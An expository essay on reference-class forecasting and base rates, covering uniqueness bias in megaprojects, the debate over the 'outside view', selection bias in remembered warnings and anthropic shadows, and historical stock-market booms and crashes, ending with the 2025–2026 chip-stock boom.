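Kahneman's team heard the expert's figures and carried on. "Idiotically, I didn't act on it," Kahneman said in a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. Professional planners mostly hadn't asked for such figures. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts by 2006 and found no reference class forecasts among them.

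Flyvbjerg's explanation is *uniqueness bias*, the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as one of a kind. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) traces it to the non-standard designs and technologies that new projects often use, which make them seem more different from other projects than they are. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that people confuse what is new locally with what is new anywhere. A city's first metro is new to that city, but many other cities have built one. Every patient is also unique, but doctors have learned a great deal from what patients have in common.

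*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) tested whether believing a project is unique does any harm. In a sample of 219 projects, those that managers perceived as more unique performed worse. This could be because unusual projects really are harder. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) makes that explanation less likely. Across more than 1,300 IT projects, it found no correlation between how unique a project was and how unique it seemed to its managers, but perceived uniqueness still went with poor performance. This doesn't prove that the belief causes the failures, since a manager may also call a project unique because it is already in trouble.

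If people's sense that their case is special is unrelated to whether it is, that sense has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the odds. Someone who claims "this time is different" therefore has to name a difference that others can check. *The Uniqueness Trap* recommends assuming that somebody, somewhere, has done something similar and, if no such project turns up, breaking the new one into parts that do have precedents. This is good advice for a tunnel, but it is less safe for a claim about how the parts will work together, because each part can have an excellent record in projects that never combined them.

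### Does the method improve forecasts?

The record of infrastructure costs is stable enough to use. In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg (2013) reports on 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine in ten went over budget, rail projects by an average of 45 percent, and cost estimates did not improve in 70 years. Adding the usual overrun to a new estimate would, on average, have brought it closer to the final cost.

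But this is an argument that the method should work, and a direct test would compare adjusted budgets with what the projects finally cost. Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper could not make that comparison because it described the method's first use. The comparison would also be hard to interpret. As Flyvbjerg admits, builders may spend a larger reserve simply because it is there, so a higher forecast could itself raise the final cost.

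Experiments on people avoid that difficulty. In one that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Students who first had to recall their own entrance scores and those of their peers gave expectations about 20 percent lower, though they were still overconfident.

The best evidence from real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave some forecasters less than an hour of training and compared them with an untrained group over four years. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Trained forecasters did 6 to 11 percent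 better. The training covered looking for reference classes, but it also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence, among other things. Chang and colleagues left it to later work to find out which parts helped.

With language models, researchers can test one piece of forecasting advice at a time. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 prompts. One prompt asked for the historical frequency of similar events before the details of the case. In a simple comparison, it lowered the Brier score by 0.016 from a typical level of about 0.21, a statistically significant gain. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, the gain was 0.011 and no longer significant. A prompt to consider several reference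 classes had no reliable effect in either analysis. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts significantly worse and moved them further towards 0 and 100 percent. In a second study, which added two reasoning models, no combination of prompts reliably helped.

These models are now well out of date. The prompts supplied no data, so a model told to start from the base rate had to produce one from memory. The result is a reason to doubt that the advice "think of the base rate" does much alone, but it is little evidence about what happens when someone provides a real count. Designers of forecasting systems still use the advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, tells agents to anchor their first estimate on a reference class.

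### The quarrel over the "outside view"

Two terms that came out of Kahneman and Tversky's work are now used well beyond planning. People taking the *inside view* predict a case from its own details, while people taking the *outside view* predict it from the results of similar cases. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people who discuss AI should stop using the terms.

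Kokotajlo noticed people, himself included, using "outside view" to mean extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. By his estimate, only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. The forecasting experiments had supported reference classes, and people were giving the other methods credit for that evidence. He recommended that people say which method they are using, because a listener who hears that something is unlikely "on the outside view" can't tell whether the speaker has a dataset or just a feeling that the idea is weird.

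The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that people would call the same habits "reference class forecasting" and keep picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted. He said the method had done well in studies where the new case was the same kind as the old ones, as when someone predicts how late this year's Christmas presents will be from how late they were in earlier years. He proposed calling the reasoning an analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from one another. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added analogy to his list as a separate method, with smaller samples and weaker similarities. Another commenter thought the difference was only one of degree, since treating next Christmas like the last ten also takes judgment, even if that judgment is easy.

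Yudkowsky's rule excludes many bad comparisons, but a class can pass it if its members have little in common. Coffee, marijuana and violent video games differ so much from each other that AI hardly stands out among them. Read literally, the rule might allow "things that people once feared" as a reference class for AI, which is surely not what Yudkowsky intended. The rule should also require that the examples resemble each other in something that affects how they turn out.

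A later review of Kokotajlo's post disagreed with its main recommendation, which was to taboo the term "outside view". The reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving those words up. Tabooing a word, in the reviewer's account, was originally meant to remind people why they had the concept before they went back to using it. The reviewer had also seen the slogan "taboo the outside view" do more harm than good in conversation, and would have preferred a milder suggestion to ask people what they mean. A second reviewer kept both "inside view" and "outside view" to distinguish reasoning from mechanisms from reasoning from patterns, without assuming that either had scientific backing.

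Kokotajlo called the milder version very sensible but stood by his own. The remaining disagreement is about vocabulary. All three would ask anyone who cites the outside view which reference class they mean, and most of the damage comes from not asking.

### Testing a class

A forecaster should choose the class of past cases before knowing its base rate. Suppose claims of a broad type come true 20 percent of the time, and five separate classes each contain ten of them. Any one class has an 11 percent chance of containing no true claims, but the chance that at least one of the five contains none is 43 percent. If one does, a sceptic who looks through all five can truthfully cite ten failures out of ten. An enthusiast can likewise pick the class with the most successes. Arup could not choose its class this way for the Edinburgh tram, because the Department for Transport had published its categories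 and uplifts two months earlier.

The class also needs enough independent cases. Yudkowsky's example of bad practice is a class of five historical events that all ended the same way. If Templeton's 20 percent of claims come true, five in a row will still fail about a third of the time, so five failures don't rule out that rate. Flyvbjerg's projects come from many countries and decades, so no single recession or minister could have caused all their overruns.

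Even a long record is a poor guide unless the cases share a cause of the outcome. Perpetual motion machines all fail because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every design. For transport projects the cause is less obvious. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, objected to an article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo that blamed bad forecasts on honest optimism. He thought that they underrated deliberate "cooking" of the figures. He argued that ordinary technical mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improved, and neither had happened. Optimism could explain the direction of the errors, but he doubted that a whole profession would fail to learn for decades. Cities do have a motive to underestimate costs, because they compete for limited funds and the project that looks cheapest on paper tends to win.

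If Flyvbjerg is right that promoters underestimate costs because they gain from low estimates, a project with a new kind of train still belongs in the same class as past projects, because its promoters have the same incentive. A project whose promoters must pay for any overrun themselves might be different, even if it uses the same trains.

Finally, the conclusion should hold when a different reasonable class is used. In the interview on Conversable Economist, Kahneman advised picking several classes and thinking more if their statistics disagree. They often will. The crash rate after market booms depends on how one defines a boom, and people have proposed very different classes for warnings about AI. The disagreement doesn't always matter. Suppose one reasonable class gives a claim a 5 percent chance of being true and another gives it 20 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises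 these to 14 and 43 percent, so the claim is probably false whichever class one prefers. A likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 30 and 67 percent, so whether the record seems to refute the claim or the evidence seems to overcome the record depends on which class one chose.

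## Which predictions are remembered and how their outcomes are recorded

Once a forecaster has chosen a class of past cases, someone has to find them. No one kept a register of the last century's warnings and forecasts, so most counts begin with the ones people still repeat, and whether people repeat a prediction often depends on how it turned out. People still tell stories about prophets who named the wrong day for the end of the world, but few tell stories about the doctors who warned early that smoking causes lung cancer, because everybody now believes it. The bias can also favor predictions that came true. Histories of market booms, for example, mostly cover the ones that burst, which can make warnings of a crash look more reliable than they were.

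### Correcting for memory

If people remember failures and successes at different rates, a short formula recovers the true odds:

true odds = remembered odds × (share of failures remembered / share of successes remembered)

If 30 of 100 warnings came true, and people remember half of the 70 failures (35) but a tenth of the 30 successes (3), then 3 of the 38 remembered warnings came true, or about 8 percent. Multiplying the remembered odds of 3 to 35 by the ratio of the two rates of remembering, 0.5/0.1 = 5, gives 15 to 35, which equals the actual odds of 30 to 70.

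To correct a record for uneven memory, we need only the ratio of the share of failures people remember to the share of successes they remember. If people forget nine in ten of both, the record is shorter but its odds are about right. If the ratio is 5, the correction raises a claim's odds as much as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would, so misjudging memory can cause as large an error as misjudging evidence. A recorded success rate of 2 in 40, or 5 percent, becomes 21 percent if failures are five times as memorable as successes, and 1 percent if the reverse is true.

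The correction also magnifies the effect of chance. In the example, three of the 30 successes were preserved. It could easily have been one, which would make the corrected rate 12.5 percent, or five, which would make it 42 percent.

Remembered cases can't show how many others people forgot. Finding out requires a list compiled without regard to outcomes, and anyone who has such a list can count the outcomes directly. The sociologist Allan Mazur did this for health warnings. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, he used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless, an earlier researcher, had collected in the 1970s. With another generation of scientific knowledge available, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest. The list omits warnings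 that never became a public controversy, so 18 in 31 is a base rate only for those that did.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Other lists consist of warnings that someone had already decided were false. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked 88 such cases to see whether regulators who act before the evidence is complete often end up fighting dangers that don't exist, as critics of precaution say. They searched the literature for alleged examples and interviewed experts. Most of the cases came from a handful of books, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

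For a case to count as a "regulatory false positive", the authorities had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and colleagues accepted only four cases:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to devastate the crop again.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread.
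- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- For years it was reluctant to let companies irradiate food to kill germs.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, list all 88 cases with a verdict on each:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
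| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Authorities never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four cases in 88 are those in which governments regulated needlessly, so the figure doesn't measure how often warnings prove false. It leaves out groundless warnings that governments ignored. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, for example, is a clear false alarm, but it is listed among the 11 cases in which the authorities never acted. A track record of warnings would have to count it as a false alarm.

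The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a more basic complaint in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He called the count an excellent idea but thought its criteria labelled many very uncertain risks as "real". By his account, a risk could qualify because nobody knew a safe level of exposure, or because a company thought its own actions had contaminated its product. He also said that Hansen and colleagues had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why so few false alarms turned up.

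Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. The 2013 chapter concedes that interpreting the science is somewhat subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases "slightly" differently, but it stands by the main result because the number of cases is large. This defence is weak because a large sample doesn't help if the same criterion misclassifies many of the cases. The differences may also be more than slight. The chapter's table attributes seven of the alleged false alarms to Mazur, accepts none of them as false alarms, and classifies two, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, as real risks.

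If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could reach 36. If Cox were also right about half of the 28 "real" risks, it could reach 50. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often warnings come true. It does show that a list of failed warnings deserves little trust, because the critics' lists included acid rain, asbestos in schools and global warming.

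Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, the real dangers that governments ignored. But the agency's earlier volume, from 2001, contained only ignored dangers. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they found suitable. Two lists compiled so differently can't show which mistake is more common.

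The case for the swine flu programme rested partly on track record. When the virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one reason for alarm was that every known new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic. This record may have been a selection effect, because probably nobody would have noticed a strain that infected a few people and died out.

### Predictions that people never made

Some of the most famous failed predictions are doubtful or invented. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of it. The story may come from 1953, when his son told IBM's shareholders that the company had shown the plans for a new machine to about twenty potential customers, hoping for five orders, and had come back with eighteen. There is also no good evidence that Charles Duell, the head of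 the US Patent Office in 1899, thought that everything that can be invented had been invented. Speakers use both quotations to show that experts underestimate technology, which makes the record of sceptics look worse than it is.

The story of global cooling makes the record of people who warn look worse than it was. Critics of climate science often say that scientists in the 1970s agreed that an ice age was coming. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) surveyed scientific papers from 1965 to 1979 about the climate of the coming decades or century. They found 7 papers that pointed to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 that were neutral. The cooling papers received 12 percent of the citations.

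The myth that climate scientists in the 1970s expected global cooling had some basis. Average temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, mainly in the Northern Hemisphere, and several harsh winters prompted news coverage. *Newsweek* ran a much-quoted story in 1975, though none of the four scientists it named offered a forecast. Selective quotation also contributed to the myth. In 2003 the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a 1972 report as predicting that the present warm period would give way to the next glacial age. He left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, which said that human activity might already have put the climate on a different path.

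Magazines printed warnings of global cooling, and the warnings were wrong. They should count as failed predictions by the magazines, but not as a failed scientific consensus. The difference matters to anyone who uses the episode to predict how reliable today's climate scientists are.

### One bet and its reruns

A genuine prediction can become famous for an outcome that was largely luck. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who feared that a growing population would run short of resources, bet against the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich's side chose five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and would win if they cost more in 1990 than in 1980, after adjusting for inflation. The metals cost less, and many people have treated Simon's win as proof that warnings of scarcity are wrong.

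Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The decade of the real bet was among the 15 worst for him. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5 percent of the bets.

These figures are less reliable than they look. A bet that starts in 1950 and one that starts in 1951 share nine years of prices, so the 99 bets cover only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that split the century into ten separate decades, of which Simon won five. The data also stop in 2008, and the last ten-year period was Ehrlich's best. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports a later analysis by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie in which the winner again changes from decade to decade.

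Simon's admirers have rerun the bet too. Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* extends the data to 2019, and the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Luck or insight?* gives the result in labour time, or how long people have to work to buy the metals. By that measure, the five metals became 1.75 percent more abundant a year. But this changes the terms of the bet, because when wages rise faster than prices, a metal can become more expensive after inflation and still take less work to buy.

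Under the bet's original terms, then, each side had a nearly even chance of winning over a single decade. Ehrlich's forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s is much better evidence about his judgment, because it failed by a wide margin and its failure did not depend on when a bet began.

### Warnings that people heeded

Even a complete list of genuine predictions can give the wrong success rate if the outcomes are scored incorrectly. Suppose people acted in time on 10 of the 30 true warnings in the first example and prevented the harm. An observer who looks only at whether the harm happened will count 20 true warnings and 80 failures. If people remember successes and failures at the same rates as before, the record will contain 2 successes in 42 cases. Correcting for forgotten cases then gives a success rate of 20 percent instead of 30, because the 10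 warnings that prevented harm are still counted as failures.

The warning about the ozone layer clearly worked. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. A 1994 book, one of the sources for the 88 cases, listed the danger as a false alarm. But scientists had measured a hole in the ozone over Antarctica before the agreement. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without the agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

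The year 2000 bug is harder to score. Many programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on the day there were only scattered faults. Engineers could confirm that the bug was real by setting a system's clock forward and watching what broke. It is less clear whether unrepaired systems would have brought down power grids and banks. Some countries that did much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that the alarm was exaggerated, but they often had fewer computers to fix and used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. It seems fairest to record two predictions, a true one about faulty programs and a probably false one about the collapse of society.

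Without a test of whether the response prevented the harm, people can excuse any failed warning by saying that it was heeded. That excuse fails for the 1976 swine flu. The US government vaccinated only about 40 million of some 200 million Americans, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The vaccine can't have protected countries that never used it, so the warning was a false alarm, even if the decision to vaccinate was reasonable at the time.

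Sceptics may also count a fear as false because the feared outcome no longer bothers them. In October 2025 the blogger algon33 argued in *The doomers were right* that most of the fears people usually cite to mock warnings about AI had come true. Coffeehouses did breed revolution, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. People now accept or even welcome these changes, but the original warning was often only that they would happen.

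This complaint about scoring is fair, though some of the essay's verdicts are debatable, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Its examples are also as hand-picked as the sceptics'. The complaint applies poorly to warnings of extinction, because the two sides almost completely agree that extinction would be bad and disagree about whether it will happen.

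### Warnings that nobody could survive to confirm

No one can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone reviewing past warnings of it will find that they all failed, however many there were and however good. This makes the share of successes remembered zero, and the correction formula cannot be applied because it would require dividing by zero.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), including for catastrophes that a species might survive. Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 10 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe that leaves survivors only one time in ten. About 100 planets suffer it, and 10 of those still have inhabitants, as do the 900 planets that escaped it. Only 10 of the 910 inhabited planets have the catastrophe in their history, so their inhabitants would estimate its probability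 at about 1 percent instead of 10. The "shadow" is this gap in the record, which is largest for the deadliest events.

As long as some planets survive the catastrophe, the inhabitants can correct for the shadow. Only 10 percent of histories with the catastrophe survive, compared with all of those without it, so the inhabitants multiply their observed odds of 10 to 900 by 10 to get the correct odds of 100 to 900. The dispute is about what to conclude when the event would have left nobody alive, and in particular whether survival is then any evidence of safety.

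The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival is evidence of safety, even though observers are bound to find that they have survived. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Likewise, suppose that 1,000 inhabited planets are perfectly safe and the inhabitants of another 1,000 have an even chance of extinction each century. After five centuries, all the safe planets and about 31 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. An inhabitant who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should be confident that it is a safe one.

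The shadow is more likely to withstand this objection if all the planets share the same risk, for example because the risk depends on an unknown law of physics. A large enough universe will then have survivors whether the risk is high or low. But in 2023 Jessica Taylor argued on the forum LessWrong that survival is evidence of safety even under the rule that people usually cite in support of the shadow, which is to reason as if one were picked at random from all observers.

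In a simple version of the calculation, if every planet is safe and equally populated, one in six of the people who have lived in the first six centuries lives in the sixth. If every planet has an even chance of extinction each century, only one in 63 does, because most people lived early. Finding oneself in the sixth century therefore favours safety by a factor of about 10. This calculation counts only people up to the present. If one also counts future people, and the safe planets last for more than 64 centuries, finding oneself in the sixth century favours extinction risk instead. This is a form of the *doomsday argument*, which infers from our place in history that the end may be near. Philosophers have never agreed on what is wrong with it.

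The dispute matters little when the risk is small. Suppose people have lived for eighty years with a danger that would kill everyone if it struck. Their chance of surviving that long is 45 percent if the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and 92 percent if it is 1 in 1,000. Even someone who counts survival fully as evidence gets a likelihood ratio of only about 2 in favour of the lower risk. The dispute matters more for a yearly risk of 1 in 20, which would have left less than a 2 percent chance of survival.

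An unbroken run of failed extinction warnings is likewise quite compatible with a rate of correct warnings that nobody would accept when the outcome is the end of the human race. If independent warnings were right one time in ten, the chance of living through 40 of them would be only 1.5 percent, so anyone who counts survival as evidence can rule out a rate that high. If they were right one time in a hundred, the chance would be 67 percent.

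Better evidence comes from events that could end in disaster but usually don't. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning system report five American missiles and rightly judged it a false alarm. If an incident like that has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, nobody survives to record it in a tenth of possible histories, so a count of such incidents will be nearly complete, while most incidents with a 90 percent chance will be missing. Counts of less dangerous incidents are therefore more trustworthy, although they still depend on estimates of how close each incident came to disaster, and experts can differ widely on those.

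People can also use evidence that doesn't depend on their own survival. The Moon preserves the craters of impacts that might have wiped out life on Earth had they struck here, and the fossil record shows how long other species lasted. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that modern humans have existed to calculate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They considered whether observer selection could have distorted this estimate and found it consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals. No comparable record exists for dangers that people have created, since the oldest of these, nuclear weapons, dates only from 1945.

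## Market booms and how often they ended in a crash

Large market booms do not always end in a crash, so the claim that "this time is different" is not always wrong. Histories of bubbles mostly cover the booms that burst, so a fair test needs a list of every rise above a given size, whatever came after it. Economists have compiled several such lists, and each includes booms that did not end in a crash.

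### Forty industry booms

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize for research on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017) by examining US share prices since 1928, industry by industry. They counted a boom whenever an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares then fell at least 40 percent from a high within the next two years. Of the 40 booms they found, 21 were followed by a crash.

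In an ordinary two-year period, an industry has a 14 percent chance of such a crash, so a boom is a real warning. It moves the odds of a crash from about 1 to 6 to about even, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 7 would. The risk also grows with the size of the boom. After a rise of 50 percent the chance of a crash was 20 percent, after 100 percent it was 53 percent, and after 150 percent it was 80 percent, or 12 booms out of 15. Templeton's 20 percent for "this time is different" claims fits the most extreme booms surprisingly well, but it is much too harsh for a doubling. (These are counts of booms, and nobody recorded who said what during them. Somebody probably said it in all 40.)

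Fama was right about average returns. Over the following two years, the booms that did not crash gained another 46 percent on average and those that crashed lost 42 percent, so an investor who bought into all 40 would have roughly broken even. The market as a whole did no better and trailed safe government bills by about 10 percentage points. The 15 largest booms lost an average of 13 percent over the two years that followed.

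It is hard to profit from even a correct prediction of a crash. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices first rose another 30 percent on average and peaked about half a year after the boom qualified. The economist Robert Shiller warned of a bubble in US shares in December 1996. Prices then doubled, and at the bottom of the crash in 2003 they were still higher than at the time of the warning. The two-year rule would count this warning as a false alarm. That seems harsh, but without a time limit, anyone who predicted a crash could wait until one came and be counted as correct.

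The 40 booms also amount to fewer than 40 independent cases. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment all boomed in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all boomed before the crash of 1929. If the 40 are worth about 15 independent booms, the count is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from 27 to 78 percent. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis abroad and found 107 booms in 31 countries, of which 53 crashed, against a normal rate of 24 percent. These also amount to fewer independent cases than 107, because most of the foreign data come from 1996 or later and many countries shared the same booms.

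### What the booms that crashed had in common

Greenwood and colleagues compared the booms that crashed with the 19 that did not on eleven features, to see whether the two groups looked different beforehand. In the booms that crashed, share prices had become more volatile over the previous year, more companies had issued new shares, and the youngest companies had risen the most. The whole market was also more expensive relative to earnings, and more of the rise had come in the second of the two years, a pattern they call acceleration.

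Heavy trading did not distinguish the booms that crashed from those that did not, although people often take it as a sign of a bubble. Sales growth did not distinguish them either, because nearly all the booming industries had it. Someone who defends a boom by pointing to fast-growing sales is therefore citing something the crashed booms also had.

The useful features are only moderately strong evidence. A high rate of share issuance occurred in 9 of the 21 booms that crashed and 4 of the 19 that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 2, which raises the chance of a crash from 53 to 69 percent (9 of 13). With eleven features to test, some may appear to matter by luck. Under the strictest statistical correction, only acceleration remained statistically significant, and only at a lenient threshold. Under a looser correction, the rise in volatility and the outperformance of young companies remained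 significant as well.

### Whole markets

Booms in national stock markets appear to have ended in a crash much less often. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) collected returns since 1900 for about forty of these markets, including some that wars or revolutions shut down. In 460 cases, a market had doubled over three years. Five years later, 10.42 percent had halved, losing the whole gain, compared with 6.31 percent of markets in general. About twice as many had doubled again. Even in the 72 cases where a market doubled in a single year, only 15 percent had halved five years later.

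One of Goetzmann's early examples is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution whose shares doubled in 1602. The yield had dropped from 3 percent to 1.5, which looks like a bubble to a modern reader. An investor who sold in 1603 would have missed a twenty-year boom and waited eighty years for the price to come back down.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, did the same for a single country over a longer period. They checked every three-year window, month by month, and found 394 in which US share prices rose at least 50 percent. Within five years, 144 of these were followed by another gain of that size, 50 by a full reversal, and at least 200 by neither. Reversals were more common relative to further booms after larger gains. There were 30 further booms and 29 reversals after a 75 percent gain, and 7 further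 booms and 10 reversals after a doubling. Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that further booms outnumber reversals at every threshold, but their figures for a doubling don't fit that.

They caution that these numbers can support only weak conclusions. As with the reruns of Ehrlich's bet, the windows overlap, so a single long boom can supply dozens of the 394 episodes, and the crash of October 1929 is counted many times. The 7 further doublings and 10 reversals may come from only one or two historical episodes. They write that an exact odds ratio computed from such data should count as "anecdote, not evidence". They also warn against relying on the United States alone, because its market survived its early years and a civil war and then grew into the largest in the world, whereas Russia's market did not survive the 1917 revolution.

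### Why the counts differ

The chance of a crash after a doubling is about a half in one set of figures and about a tenth in another. Part of the gap is because industries swing more than whole markets do. When chip shares collapse, shares in food companies and banks may hold up, and the national index averages them all.

The rest comes from how a crash is defined. Suppose an industry's shares double from 100 to 200, climb another 30 percent to 260, and then drop 40 percent to 156. Greenwood and colleagues would record a crash, though an investor who bought at 100 is still 56 percent ahead and one who bought at 200 has lost 22 percent. If the price is still 156 five years after the boom, Goetzmann would not record a crash, because his definition requires a price of 100 or less.

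| Source | Boom | Bad outcome | Share after a boom | Normal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues, US industries | 100% in two years | 40% fall at any point within two years | 53% | 14% |
| Greenwood and colleagues, foreign industries | 100% in two years | 40% fall at any point within two years | 50% | 24% |
| Goetzmann, national markets | 100% in three years | Worth half or less five years later | 10% | 6% |
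| Goetzmann and colleagues, US market | 50% in three years | Whole gain lost within five years | 13% | not reported |

The findings differ less than the percentages suggest. Goetzmann and colleagues also repeated the industry study with data from 1871 to 1938 and from 1926 to 2024, and got much the same result. After a boom, prices stayed roughly flat on average, but crashes became more common.

They interpret it differently, seeing a boom mainly as a sign of volatility, which makes both crashes and further booms more likely. Greenwood and colleagues had checked for this and found that allowing for volatility made only a modest difference. But they measured volatility in the year before each boom began, so the check could miss turbulence that arose during the boom. An investor who can't afford a 40 percent loss needn't care which explanation is right, but it matters a good deal to anyone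 who argues from the crash rate that boom prices are too high, because volatility alone doesn't show that.

### The AI boom of 2025 and 2026

Chip makers have been at the centre of the AI boom. The PHLX Semiconductor Index of their shares closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). Two years earlier it had been a little above 5,000. It had therefore risen about 150 percent and beaten the wider market by more than 100 points, which puts it in the class where 53 percent of booms crashed. (The 80 percent figure applies only to industries that beat the market by 150 points as well.)

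The index then fell by more than 10 percent in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen that much in two successive months (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Around 24 November it traded at 8,808.35 (*费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至8%*, in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, 2026), a third below the October close. A 40 percent fall from that close would have taken it to about 7,930. It climbed back above 10,000 on 3 December and lost 6.4 percent the next day (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026). The test runs for two years from the month in which a boom first qualifies, so a recovery now would not settle whether this boom ended in a crash.

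The record is more reassuring for the whole US market. The S&P 500 closed at 7,301.65 on 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). That was about 60 percent above its level three years before, so it would have to fall by about 37 percent to lose the gain. In 50 of the 394 comparable windows, or 13 percent, the market lost its whole gain within five years. Going by this record, there is roughly an even chance of a crash in chip shares and perhaps a one in eight chance that the market loses everything it has gained since late 2023.

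The second figure may be too comforting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, reports that ten companies, eight of them in technology, make up 40 percent of the S&P 500. An index so dependent on one sector may behave more like an industry than national markets usually have. The S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion in the six weeks after its record on 6 October, then regained about $3 trillion on 23 November, when the chip maker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

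Two days before that rebound, Hank Smith, an investment strategist at Haverford Trust, made a pessimistic "this time is different" claim. He told NPR, for *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026), that investors were realising "it is not going to be like the previous sell-offs". AI shares had bounced straight back from those earlier falls. Pessimists use the phrase less often, but the same test applies to them. In the US record since 1792, prices had fallen by at least 20 percent over three years in 154 overlapping windows. Within five years, prices had recovered fully in 95 of these and fallen a further 20 percent in only 3. The November drop was smaller than 20 percent, and by early December the market had recovered only part of it, so Smith may yet be right.

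The revenue that defenders of the AI boom can point to is weak evidence that AI shares will escape a crash, because sales growth differed little between past booms that ended in a crash and those that didn't. Nvidia's quarterly sales passed $100 billion for the first time in November, yet its shares fell 23 percent that week. Profits relative to share prices would be better evidence.

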